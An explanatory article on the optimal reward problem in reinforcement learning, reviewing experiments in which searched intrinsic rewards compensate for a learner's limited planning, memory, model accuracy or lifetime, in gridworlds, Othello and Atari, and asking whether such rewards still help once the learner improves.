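# Why the best intrinsic reward depends on the learner's limits, and whether it still works when the learner improves

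## Rewards, learners and the search for the best reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error to collect as much as they can of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer usually decides what the agent should achieve and uses a numerical measure of it as the reward. Research since 2009 has asked whether this is the best reward to choose, and often it isn't. For example, an agent designed to catch fish may catch more of them if it is also rewarded for something else, when it has a short life, a poor memory or a faulty model of its surroundings. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward under which a given agent does best by its designer's standard. The same problem arises for animals, where evolution selects the reward and the standard is reproductive success. It would also arise for a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical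 general AI that learns by the same principles as the brain.

### Learning to fish

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a world small enough to illustrate the basic terms. It is a grid of 36 squares with some barriers, an endless supply of worms in one corner and an endless supply of fish in another. The *learner*, the agent that chooses actions and learns from the results, can step in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It can eat worms where it finds them, but to eat a fish it has to carry a worm to the fish corner as bait without eating it on the way.

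The *state* is what the learner observes at any moment (its square, its hunger, whether it has a worm). The *action* is its next move, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. After each action, the learner receives a reward of 0.04 for eating a worm, 1 for eating a fish, or 0 for anything else.

One fish is therefore worth 25 worms, and a learner that stays in the worm corner can eat a worm at every step. Fishing yields more reward if the round trip takes fewer than 25 steps, as it does in this grid. But the steps on the way to the fish give no reward, while eating a worm gives 0.04 immediately. To choose well, the learner needs a *value estimate*, a running guess at how much reward will follow from a given point, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

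Q-learning is a standard method for building such estimates from experience alone. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. When action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, the entry changes:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The learning rate α controls how far each update moves the entry, and the discount factor γ controls how much the future counts. Sorg uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 and starts the table at zero. The first time the learner eats a fish, the entry for eating there goes from 0 to 0.1. On its next trip, the entry for the step that brings it onto the fish square, worm in hand, rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The value of a fish spreads backward by roughly one step per trip, so it takes many trips before the highest entries are for picking up a worm and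 carrying it uneaten. The learner takes the action with the highest entry nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random, which is how it first finds fish.

Other learners build a model of the world and plan with it. A simple model consists of counts: if stepping east from some square has led to the next square in 9 tries out of 10, the model puts the probability at 0.9. Writing T̂(s′ | s, a) for these estimated probabilities and R for the reward, the learner works out what each action is worth over the next H steps:

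$$Q_H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{H-1}(s',a')\,\big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

H is the *planning depth*, the number of steps ahead the learner looks when it compares actions. If H is five, a reward nine steps away doesn't affect the comparison. If the counts give the learner a wrong estimate of where food is, a deeper search just repeats the error over more steps.

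### Two jobs for one reward

In the fishing world so far, the designer scores the learner by adding up worms and fish at the end, and the same numbers guide the learner through its update rule. Sorg starts from the idea that scoring and guiding the learner may call for different numbers. The standard by which a designer or evolution scores the learner is the *evaluation objective*, which papers also call objective reward, extrinsic reward or fitness. The built-in reward that the learner pursues is its *intrinsic reward*.

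Sorg's example is a chess program that the designer wants to win. The obvious reward is one for winning, but it comes only once a game, which is too rare to teach the program much about any single move. A program with a short planning depth also can't foresee that reward until the game is nearly over. Adding a reward for capturing the opponent's queen may produce a program that wins more, even though the designer doesn't value the capture for its own sake.

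Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the usual textbook picture, in which reward arrives from the environment, is seriously misleading for animals. Food is outside the animal, but the animal's own brain produces the reward signal, for instance in its dopamine system. Likewise, a robot's designer has to build the component that turns sensor readings into reward. That component is part of the robot, so the designer can choose a reward that suits the job.

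Sometimes the same reward cannot do both jobs, even in principle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal analysis of when reward can express a goal, allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does. Evolution is an extreme case, since an animal cannot observe how many descendants it will have a century after its death. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime.

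The most important reason here is that learners have limits. A *limitation* is any feature of a learner that keeps it from the best possible behaviour when its reward is the evaluation objective. A substitute reward can help even a learner that maximises it poorly, as long as the resulting behaviour scores better on the evaluation objective. A chess program that looks two moves ahead cannot find a checkmate thirty moves away, but it can find a queen to capture now, so a reward for captures may help it win. Sorg concedes that it is not obvious why a new reward should help, since a learner that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others.

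The substitute reward may well be wrong for a better player. A reward for capturing queens could only hurt a perfect player, which would sometimes take the queen when it should have gone for the king. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) openly accepts this drawback. It suggests that designers may want to consider rewards that change which policy is optimal, because a bounded agent might then settle on behaviour they prefer.

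In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against all this, warning designers to use reward to convey what they want done, not how to do it. Hand-made hints can go wrong. In an experiment that Sorg recounts, a simulated bicycle rider received a bonus for travelling towards its goal and no penalty for travelling away, and it rode in circles. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), which Barto co-wrote with Singh, Lewis and colleagues, quotes the advice and keeps it as a caution for designers working from intuition, but argues that rewards containing useful prior knowledge do exist and that extensive search can find them.

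### The formula and its guarantee

The optimal reward problem states what such a search is looking for. In Sorg's notation M is the environment, G is the learner and G(R) is that learner with reward R built in. Putting G(R) into M produces a history h, the full record of what the learner observed and did. U(h) is the score of that history on the evaluation objective, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards under consideration. Then

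$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

In words, R* is the reward in the set that gives the highest expected evaluation score when this learner pursues it in this environment.

The reward R affects the score only through what the learner G does with it, so changing G's memory, planning depth, exploration or lifetime can change which reward is best. Changing the world M can do the same. A question about the best reward for fishing therefore needs to specify the learner, the world and the set of candidate rewards.

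Finding the best reward involves two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is ordinary learning or planning, in which the learner looks for behaviour that earns its intrinsic reward. The *outer search* looks for the reward itself. In its simplest form, it gives a candidate reward to a fresh learner, runs the learner for a lifetime, and records its score on the evaluation objective. It repeats this over many lifetimes and averages the scores before moving to the next candidate. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 candidates this way in one of their 2009 experiments. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) replaced the exhaustive search with gradient ascent. They calculated how a small change in the reward would alter the learner's updates and therefore its score, then adjusted the reward to raise the score.

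By definition, no reward in 𝓡 gives learner G a higher expected score than R* does. So if the evaluation objective is itself in 𝓡, R* gives G an expected score at least as high as the objective does.

So a designer who includes the evaluation objective among the candidates and finds the true optimum loses nothing on average by searching. Sorg notes that this holds even if the learner discounts the future and the designer does not. But the guarantee applies only to the learner used in the search. A different learner, such as a deeper planner, could score higher or lower with R* than with the evaluation objective.

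Practical searches also work with noisy estimates, so the top candidate may owe some of its lead to luck. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared 240 candidate rewards on two gridworld tasks. The top candidate from an evolutionary search scored 0.707 during the search and 0.587 when fresh learners repeated the tasks. The other two evolutionary finalists also scored lower on the repeat, while three finalists from a purely random search scored higher.

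The same experiments show how quickly the guarantee lapses when the environment changes. The rewards in Metoyer's search worked like bodily needs. Events such as picking up an object relieved a need, and the relief was rewarding. Metoyer then gave new learners an extra action, absent during the search, that reset every need to zero without penalty. On a task with a locked door, average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below what the learner achieved with the task reward alone. This experiment added a shortcut to the environment and kept the learning algorithm the same. A more capable learner might find shortcuts that already existed, which is one reason to expect similar trouble from a change in G.

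Sorg imagines a designer who can build any agent, without limits on computation. The best such agent achieves the highest possible expected score when its reward is the evaluation objective, so no other reward can do better. So wherever R* strictly beats the evaluation objective, the learner had a limitation, and R* was at least partly compensating for it. This result does not identify the limitation or show how much of R* would still be useful without it.

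### Evolution as the outer search

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that both evolved and learned in 1991, before the formula was proposed. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes the method, each creature inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that scored how well things were going. The scoring network stayed fixed for life, while learning adjusted the action network to get higher scores. Evolution therefore determined what counted as good, and each creature learned how to get it during its lifetime.

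Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto gave the general definition in 2009. Fitness replaces the designer's score and is averaged over a distribution of environments, because a reward evolves across many animals in many places. Sorg's single environment covers this case too, since it can begin with a coin toss that decides which world the learner is in. Singh, Lewis and Barto said their work differed from Ackley and Littman's because the earlier simulation had no theoretical framework and evolved *secondary* reward, which animals normally acquire by learning what predicts food or pain. They were searching for *primary* reward, which is there from birth.

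Psychologists had long made a different distinction, between extrinsic motivation (doing something for a specific rewarding outcome) and intrinsic motivation (doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable). The term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to Harry Harlow's 1950 paper on rhesus monkeys, which would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and exploring does not lose its appeal when food stops following. This is evidence against the explanation that curiosity is secondary, a habit that animals pick up because exploring has led to meals.

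Singh and colleagues conclude in the 2010 paper that curiosity and hunger are both primary rewards, and that both exist because they raised fitness. The behaviours they reward differ in how directly they lead to reproductive success. Sex leads to it more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors of success. They therefore regard the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one of degree. In one of the 2009 searches, for example, only relief from hunger counted towards fitness, but the best reward penalised thirst because a thirsty learner in that world could not eat. Under this view, a built-in reward for food is intrinsic in the same sense as one for novelty. This usage is not universal, and Zheng and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for the reward that defines the task.

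An innate component of an animal's reward, such as hunger or curiosity, is called a *drive*. Natural selection can revise drives, but only over generations. Abrantes and colleagues point out that the best reward keeps changing when other animals are also learning and evolving, because they alter each animal's environment. A learner can change much faster than its drives. A child grows up with most of its innate rewards in place, and an engineer can double a program's planning depth in an afternoon without changing its reward.

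Some rewards still work when the learner changes. Zheng and colleagues report that rewards they trained with one kind of agent also helped agents of other kinds. But if a drive was useful partly because it made up for a learner's weakness, that compensation has no obvious purpose once the learner improves and the weakness is gone, and the drive can still influence behaviour.

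## Rewards that make up for short planning, missing memory and wrong models

If a good reward partly makes up for a learner's weaknesses, different weaknesses should call for different rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with five experiments, four of them in small foraging worlds. In each experiment, they took a learner with a known limitation and built its reward as a weighted sum of a few *reward features*, such as whether it had just eaten. They searched for the weights that led to the highest score on the evaluation objective.

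In the foraging worlds, the evaluation objective is the number of worms eaten per step, over a run so long that early mistakes hardly count. Sorg explains that this measure is designed not to reflect how fast the learner learns. Any gain from a new reward must therefore come from correcting a weakness that more experience would not fix.

### Short planning

The first world is a three-by-three grid. Walls between the rows make each one a dead-end corridor, and the learner has to return to the left-hand column to change corridors. A single worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the learner eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The learner can always see its own position, its hunger and the worm.

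Sorg and colleagues varied the planning depth of a learner that builds its model from counts. At depth 0, every value is zero, so the learner acts at random. At depth 1, it takes the action with the most immediate reward.

In the worst case, the learner has just eaten at the end of the top corridor and the next worm is at the end of the bottom one. It needs six moves to get there and one step to eat, and the reward arrives on the step after that. A learner of depth 8 can therefore foresee the reward from anywhere in the grid, but a learner of depth 4 often can't. When it foresees no reward, it values every action at zero and moves at random until it is close enough to the worm to foresee one.

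Sorg and colleagues wanted a reward that would make this wandering systematic. They used a *recency reward*, which pays the learner for doing something it has not done lately in the same situation. Richard Sutton had used a similar reward in 1990 for a learner whose world kept changing although its model assumed a fixed one. The full reward is

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

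Here φ_E is 1 when the learner has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the learner last took action a in state s. The recency feature is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The weights β_E and β_c set how much eating and recency count. With β_E = 1 and β_c = 0, the reward is the evaluation objective.

The planner stays as simple as before. It updates c after every real step, but while it looks ahead it treats the current recency rewards as fixed, even though its own moves would change them. Even so, when no worm is in range, a positive β_c makes the planner prefer the moves it has gone longest without making, and these lead it out of the corridor it has just searched.

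Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9, using runs of 10,000 steps. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change what the learner does, so they needed to search only over the signs and relative sizes of the weights. They then compared the best reward at each depth with the evaluation objective over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials.

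The searched reward gave a large gain at planning depths between 0 and 8. At some depths, a learner with this reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps deeper with the evaluation objective. There was no gain at depth 0, because a learner that does not plan makes no use of any reward. There was also none at depth 8 and above, because the evaluation objective already produced the best possible behaviour.

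The most limited learner therefore did not gain the most. To benefit, a learner must plan far enough ahead to respond to the reward, but not so far that it no longer needs the help. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limitation, though this is the only one of their foraging experiments that varied the limitation step by step. They also searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a learner keeps the reward found at depth 4 and starts planning at depth 8.

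Sorg points out a second, less obvious difference between the learner's goal and the designer's in this experiment. The learner's planner discounts later rewards slightly, with γ = 0.99, although the designer counts every worm equally. Without the discount, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead would value a worm at the far edge of its plan as highly as one it could eat now, so it would have no reason to hurry.

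### Missing memory

The second experiment uses the same grid but hides the worm until the learner is standing on it. The learner can now plan to any depth, but it treats its current observation (its position, its hunger and whether it is on a worm) as if it were the full state of the world. It has no record of which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal.

| Learner | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step |
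|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded with the evaluation objective | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded with the best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Tracks where food can still be | – | – | 0.1153 |

The learner ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps when its reward was the evaluation objective, far fewer than a learner that moved at random. It ate nearly 15,000 with the best reward found. Singh and colleagues ran the same test with lives of 10,000 steps, and learners ate an average of about 1 worm with the evaluation objective, 61 when moving at random and 409 with the same weights found by search.

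The learner gets stuck because its model predicts food by counting what the learner has found before. Once the learner has found a worm at the end of a corridor, the model gives some chance of finding another there, though a new worm never appears where the learner has just eaten. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance without bringing it to zero, while the model predicts no food at all at an end where the learner has never found any. So the learner keeps going back to the same empty end. Even unlimited planning doesn't help, because the plans are correctly calculated from the model's false prediction.

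The recency reward breaks this loop. Every return to the empty end makes those moves more recent and therefore less rewarding, until a neglected corridor becomes more attractive. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting behaviour to a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. The weight on recency is almost seven times the weight on eating. Sorg explains that it has to be this large to outweigh the model's false prediction of food nearby as well as encourage exploration. The weight on eating cannot be zero, because the learner would then eat worms only by accident.

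This gain comes partly from information as well as motivation. To calculate c, some part of the agent has to remember when it last took each action in each place. The learner's model can't access that record, so a reward based on it supplies some of the memory the learner lacks. This memory is cruder than that of the learner in the last row of the table, which works out which ends could still hold the worm and eats about 50% more.

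A related experiment by Sorg shows that a partial improvement can make such a learner worse. The worm was again hidden. Learners that kept the evaluation objective as their reward did worse when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one. Other learners used a gradient method to adjust the weight on recency as they went along, and this adjustment helped much more when they planned further ahead. Deeper planning was useful only once the reward had stopped the learner from chasing food that wasn't there.

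### Wrong models

The learner in the third and fourth experiments also plans to unlimited depth, but its model relies on assumptions that are false in some places. The learner always sees where the food is and whether it is hungry. To save computation, its model predicts position, food and hunger separately, each from only a few of the current observations.

In the *Dark Room* world, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners, and the direct route between them runs through a two-square dark room. The learner's position sensor gives the same reading in both squares. The learner's model predicts the next position from only the current reading and the chosen move, but in the dark that position also depends on how the learner came in. With the evaluation objective as its reward, the learner repeatedly enters the room and comes out on the side it entered from, each time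 expecting some chance of emerging on the other.

The *Windy* world has a large fan in one square instead of a dark room. The fan always blows away from the worm, and a learner in that square fails to move as intended 95% of the time. The learner models its next position as independent of the worm's position, so it misses that the wind is always against it and tries to push through when walking round would be quicker.

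Sorg and colleagues gave the search two new features to combine with eating. One measures how badly the model predicts what follows an action, and it has to distinguish a wrong model from a random world. In both worlds, one move in ten fails at random, so even a correct model makes prediction errors. If the model correctly gives a move a 0.9 chance of success, the error is +0.1 when the move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, and over many tries these errors average to zero. Where the model is wrong, recent errors tend to average above or below zero. The feature is the square of a moving average of these errors, so it grows where the model is unreliable and stays small where the world is only random.

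The other new feature is a bonus for actions the learner has rarely taken, proportional to 1/(n + 1) after n tries. A new learner predicts poorly everywhere, so a penalty for poor prediction alone would discourage it from learning anything. The bonus gets it to try each action and then fades. The recency reward never fades, because an action always becomes attractive again when the learner hasn't taken it for a while.

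In both worlds, the search gave eating a positive weight, prediction error a large negative weight and the bonus a small positive weight. Scores are in worms per step.

| Reward | Eating | Prediction error | Rarely tried actions | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Evaluation objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in the Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
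| Best found in the Windy world | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best behaviour that avoids the trouble spot | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The new reward made the learner avoid places it could not predict. This raised the score more than sixfold in the Dark Room and more than doubled it in the Windy world. The learner's model did not improve, but the learner no longer relied on the part that was wrong.

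Each reward also did well in the world where the search had not tried it. The Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, slightly below the 0.0806 scored by the reward found there. The Windy reward matched the Dark Room reward in the Dark Room, within the margin of error, and rounding the weights made almost no difference. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary sign that such rewards can be robust. The learner was identical in both worlds, including its tendency to rely on a model that had become wrong. A reward aimed at a learner's weakness can plausibly still work in a new world if the learner has the same weakness there.

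In the Dark Room, the benchmark in the bottom row is the best a learner can do while staying out of the dark. A learner that remembers how it came in would probably walk straight through the room, but Sorg did not build one. The reward therefore motivates a detour that suits the learner without this memory, but that a better learner would have no reason to take. Sorg gives this reward as an example of one that compensates for a severe limitation by producing behaviour quite unlike the best behaviour.

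The fifth experiment used Acrobot instead of foraging. In Acrobot, a standard task, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. The learner used Q-learning and could only approximate its values. It did better with a reward of roughly −0.1 plus the height of the tip than with the evaluation objective as its reward, at every resolution of the approximation except the coarsest, where the estimates were too crude to make use of the height.

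These results all come from searches in particular worlds, but control theorists have proved something more general about planners with wrong models. Many industrial controllers use *model predictive control*. They plan a limited number of steps ahead with a model, take the first action and then plan again. At each step they minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the sign reversed. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, under some conditions, a planner with a wrong model still chooses the best policy for the real world if its designer changes the cost in the right way. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves a version in which a planner with both a limited depth and an inexact model recovers the best policy and the correct values.

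The proof shows how a reward can cancel a model's errors. Write Q\*(s, a) for the true long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, and V\*(s) for the value of acting perfectly from the start. The difference A\* = Q\* − V\* is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. With signs changed from cost to reward, the altered objective makes the planner's total for a policy π over N steps equal to

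$$Q^*(s,\pi(s)) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A^*\big(\hat{s}_k,\pi(\hat{s}_k)\big)\right]$$

where the ŝ_k are the future states that the wrong model predicts. The perfect policy gives every term its highest possible value, whichever states the model predicts. The planner can be wrong about where it will end up and still choose the right action now.

The theorem establishes that a fully compensating reward exists, but anyone who could calculate Q\* and V\* for the real world would already have solved the problem. The designer therefore has to approximate the reward by search or learning. The theorem also assumes that the planner observes the true state, so it fits the Windy world, where the learner sees everything and only its predictions are wrong, better than the Dark Room, where two different squares look the same. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) continues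 this work by seeking conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a planner with a deterministic model to reach the best policy.

### Whether the benefit vanishes as limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues define six agents to state what their experiments were meant to show. The agents differ in their reward and in their *settings*, which are everything else about an agent's design, including planning depth and learning rate.

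| | Settings the designer usually picks | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings without any limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded with the evaluation objective | A | B | C |
| Rewarded with the best reward available | D | E | F |

"Without any limits" means that the designer may choose any rule for turning past observations into actions. Each step right or down in the table adds options and removes none, so the expected score cannot fall. By definition, then, the expected scores satisfy A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E.

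The title of the 2010 paper makes a stronger claim, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E does strictly better than B in many environments. Finding the best settings within realistic limits is too hard in practice, so their experiments compare A with D instead. The experiments show that a new reward can help a particular limited learner, but they do not rule out that a designer could have got the same improvement by choosing better settings and keeping the evaluation objective.

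The paper also conjectures that the benefit disappears for an unlimited agent, but its lettering is confusing here. As printed, the conjecture is that E and F perform equally well, which would mean that the right reward could make up for a learner's limits completely. The memory experiment is evidence against this, because the learner got only 0.0745 worms per step with the best reward found, while a learner with a proper memory got 0.1153. The paper's reason for the conjecture is that an unlimited agent can already do as well as possible with the evaluation objective, which is a reason to expect C and F to be equal instead.

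Sorg's thesis confirms this reading. It drops the first column of the table, reletters the other four agents, and explicitly states that the two unlimited agents do not differ. The equality of C and F has been proved, since it is the case where the designer can build any agent.

The path to that endpoint remains a conjecture. Sorg and colleagues write that rewards have less opportunity to help as the set of available agents expands. The planning experiment supports this for depths near 8, but between depth 0 and the middle depths the benefit grew as the learner improved. In the hidden-worm world, the learner had unlimited planning depth but still depended heavily on its special reward because its memory was still poor. A learner stops needing a compensating reward only when it loses every limitation that matters in its world, and improving one ability but not another may increase the need.

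### Planners in larger games

A computer can work out every possible plan to a given depth in a grid of nine squares, but in a board game or video game it has to sample plans. UCT, a widely used tree search method, simulates a limited number of games from the current position, each to a limited length. It favors moves that have done well so far, while giving some preference to those it has rarely tried, and values each move by its average result.

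Sorg identifies three sources of error in this method. The imagined games stop too early, there are too few of them for a precise average, and the first ones include poor moves whose results stay in the average. The traditional remedy, used in chess programs, is to add a *leaf value*, an estimate of how good the position is where each imagined game stops. Leaf values have the same effect on these planners as potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

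A leaf value makes up for the part of the game beyond the end of the plan. Sampling errors arise at every move before that, so a reward that applies along the whole path has more opportunity to correct them. Sorg tested this in small mazes with pits, where moves sometimes slipped, using a planner that sampled only two outcomes for each action. Given exactly correct leaf values, the planner did better looking one step ahead than three, because the added sampling error outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead. With general rewards that a gradient method had tuned to the planner, it came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth tested.

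Sorg then turned to Othello, a board game with around 10²⁸ positions. The learner played black against a fixed opponent that used UCT with the evaluation objective, which was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Both sides simulated 100 games before each move. The learned reward had a weight for each of the 64 squares, added if black held the square and subtracted if white did. One version applied these weights to every position along a simulated game, and the other used them only as leaf values.

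As in the corridor world, rewards along the path helped most at intermediate planning depths. When both players looked 2 moves ahead, these rewards did no better than leaf values. At 16 moves, they beat every kind of leaf value that Sorg tried. At 32 moves, the best rewards and the best leaf values were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg's explanation is that short plans leave little room for errors along the way, while 32-move plans are too long for either method to correct the estimates with only 100 samples.

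The middle learner also played well in absolute terms, averaging about 0.94 per game against the opponent that looked 2 moves ahead. A learner that looked only 2 moves ahead, with leaf values learned from a million games of self-play, averaged 0.88. The longer plan with a reward fitted to it did better than the short plan with a good estimate at its end.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to 25 Atari games. The UCT planner simulated 100 futures of 100 frames each. A neural network took the last four screens as input and produced a bonus for each action, which the planner added to the change in game score. Training adjusted only this bonus, not the planner, over at most 5,000 games or a million steps.

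The bonus significantly raised the score in 18 of the 25 games, and in 4 of them it multiplied the score by more than ten. Calculating it increased the time per decision from 200 milliseconds to about 300, so Guo and colleagues also gave the ordinary planner the extra time, letting it either look 200 frames ahead or simulate 200 futures. The planner with the bonus beat the better of these two versions in 15 of the 18 games, all except Asterix, Robotank and Space Invaders.

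| Game | Score as reward, 100 frames | Score as reward, 200 frames | Score plus learned bonus, 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 72,968 | 121,472 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 826,785 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |

Deeper planning could replace the bonus more fully in some games than in others. In Breakout, doubling the depth gave about two thirds of the bonus's gain, and in Asterix it gave more than the bonus did. In Q\*Bert and Star Gunner it gave only a small part. Guo and colleagues looked at individual moves to see what the bonus did. In Q\*Bert the player hops around a pyramid, and the score doesn't change when it steps off the edge or during the long fall that follows. The learned bonus penalised the step itself. In Ms. Pac-Man it rewarded turning away from an enemy before the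 danger showed in the score. A planner with enough depth and samples could in principle foresee both dangers without the bonus, so here the bonus made up for limits on the planner's depth and sampling.

Guo and colleagues counted the time needed to use the bonus, but not the thousands of games needed to learn it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) had already examined the computation needed to find a better reward. In *weak mitigation*, a better reward than the evaluation objective exists, regardless of how it is found. In *strong mitigation*, an agent that spends part of its computing time finding a better reward outperforms one that spends all of it on planning.

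Bratman and colleagues' agent has two parts. One chooses a reward, observes how the evaluation objective changes, and adjusts its choice, while the other plans with the current reward. They first tested the agent in a slightly larger corridor world, where each corridor ends in a permanent supply of poor food and one also holds food worth a hundred times as much. The ordinary planners looked between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the agent that learned its reward did better than the ordinary planners. With more time, planning deeper worked better than learning a reward, and at depth 11 the ordinary planner behaved perfectly.

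Bratman and colleagues found similar crossing points for UCT. When they gave the planners a model of the world, learning a reward was worth the computing time it took only below about 8 milliseconds per decision in a larger foraging world and below about 2 milliseconds in one with dark rooms. When the planners had to learn their own models, the reward-learning agents did better at every setting tested. The researchers attribute this partly to rewards for exploring, which helped the planners learn their models faster. More computing time could not replace the learned reward in this case, because the planners lacked experience.

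In a simulated taxi task, the agent learned to choose a different reward for each situation, which in effect gave the planner nearby subgoals on the way to delivering a passenger. When the planner was given the model, this beat ordinary planning if each decision had to be made in less than about 4 milliseconds. It failed when the planner was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the part choosing the reward could not adapt fast enough because the planner's response to each reward kept changing.

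They found no crossing point in Othello. On both a 6 × 6 and a full 8 × 8 board, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search they tried, yet the agent that learned its reward still won more often when both agents had equal time. In the corridor, a special reward became unnecessary once the planner could look just 11 steps ahead. The Othello planners looked at most 25 moves ahead in a game that lasts about 60, and at that depth a reward fitted to their limits was still worth the extra time.

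## Rewards that make up for short lifetimes and weak exploration

The foraging experiments with faulty models and poor memories used runs so long that early mistakes hardly affected the score. A learner can also fail because it runs out of time. The Q-learner in Sorg's fishing world observes everything it needs and would eventually learn to fish from the evaluation objective alone. But scoring stops after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and by then the learner may not have finished learning.

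### Worms or fish

Sorg calls this world Fish-or-Bait. As before, a fish scores 1 and a worm 0.04. Sorg varied the horizon from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward for each horizon. Each candidate reward assigned one of 39 values between −1 and 1 to each of three conditions: having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and neither.

| Horizon in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Source of nearly all the score |
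|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

On the shortest horizons, the learner has no time to discover fishing, so the reward for fish makes no difference. On middle horizons, it could learn to fish but would have too few steps left to make up for the time spent learning. The best reward therefore penalizes eating fish, which keeps the learner in the worm corner. At 26,000 steps or more, fishing is worth learning and the main risk is that the learner eats its bait, so the best reward penalizes eating bait.

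A rough calculation shows why the change comes where it does. Eating worms for 26,000 steps scores at most 1,040. A learner with the reward found for that horizon takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and it can match that score in the remaining 14,000 steps by catching a fish every 13 or 14 steps.

Sorg compared these rewards with the evaluation objective plus a constant, choosing the best constant at every horizon. Adding the same constant to all three values preserves the designer's preferences but changes what a new learner tries first. Even with the best constant, the learner switched to fish only at a horizon of about 40,000 steps. The searched reward scored higher at every horizon. Its lead was small up to 25,000 steps, rose sharply from 26,000, and stayed at about 450 points beyond 40,000. A steady lead would be expected if both learners end up fishing equally well but one starts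 sooner.

The switch also depends on how the learner explores. In the main experiment, the learner acted at random one time in ten. When Sorg raised this rate, the best reward kept favouring worms up to longer horizons. Eating is one of six possible actions, so at the original rate a learner carrying a worm has a 1 in 60 chance per step of eating it by accident. If half its actions are random, the chance is 1 in 12. Fishing then takes longer to learn, so a lifetime that was long enough to learn it may now be too short.

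On the middle horizons, the best reward reverses the evaluation objective's ranking of fish and worms. Sorg concludes that, in general, an optimal reward need not preserve the designer's preferences. The reversed ranking is right only because the agent learns slowly. An agent that already knew how to fish would have reason to do so even in a life of 1,000 steps, since a round trip takes fewer than 25. An observer who saw only the reward for a 20,000-step life would wrongly conclude that the designer prefers worms to fish.

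### Playing with boxes

In Fish-or-Bait, every learner lives in the same world. Singh and colleagues searched for a reward that would work in several worlds, so the reward could not depend on where the food was. Each world is also a 6 × 6 grid, with walls dividing it into four connected rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box, and the boxes can change corners only between lives. A closed box normally holds prey. When the learner opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the learner has to eat then or the prey escapes. An open box has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the score.

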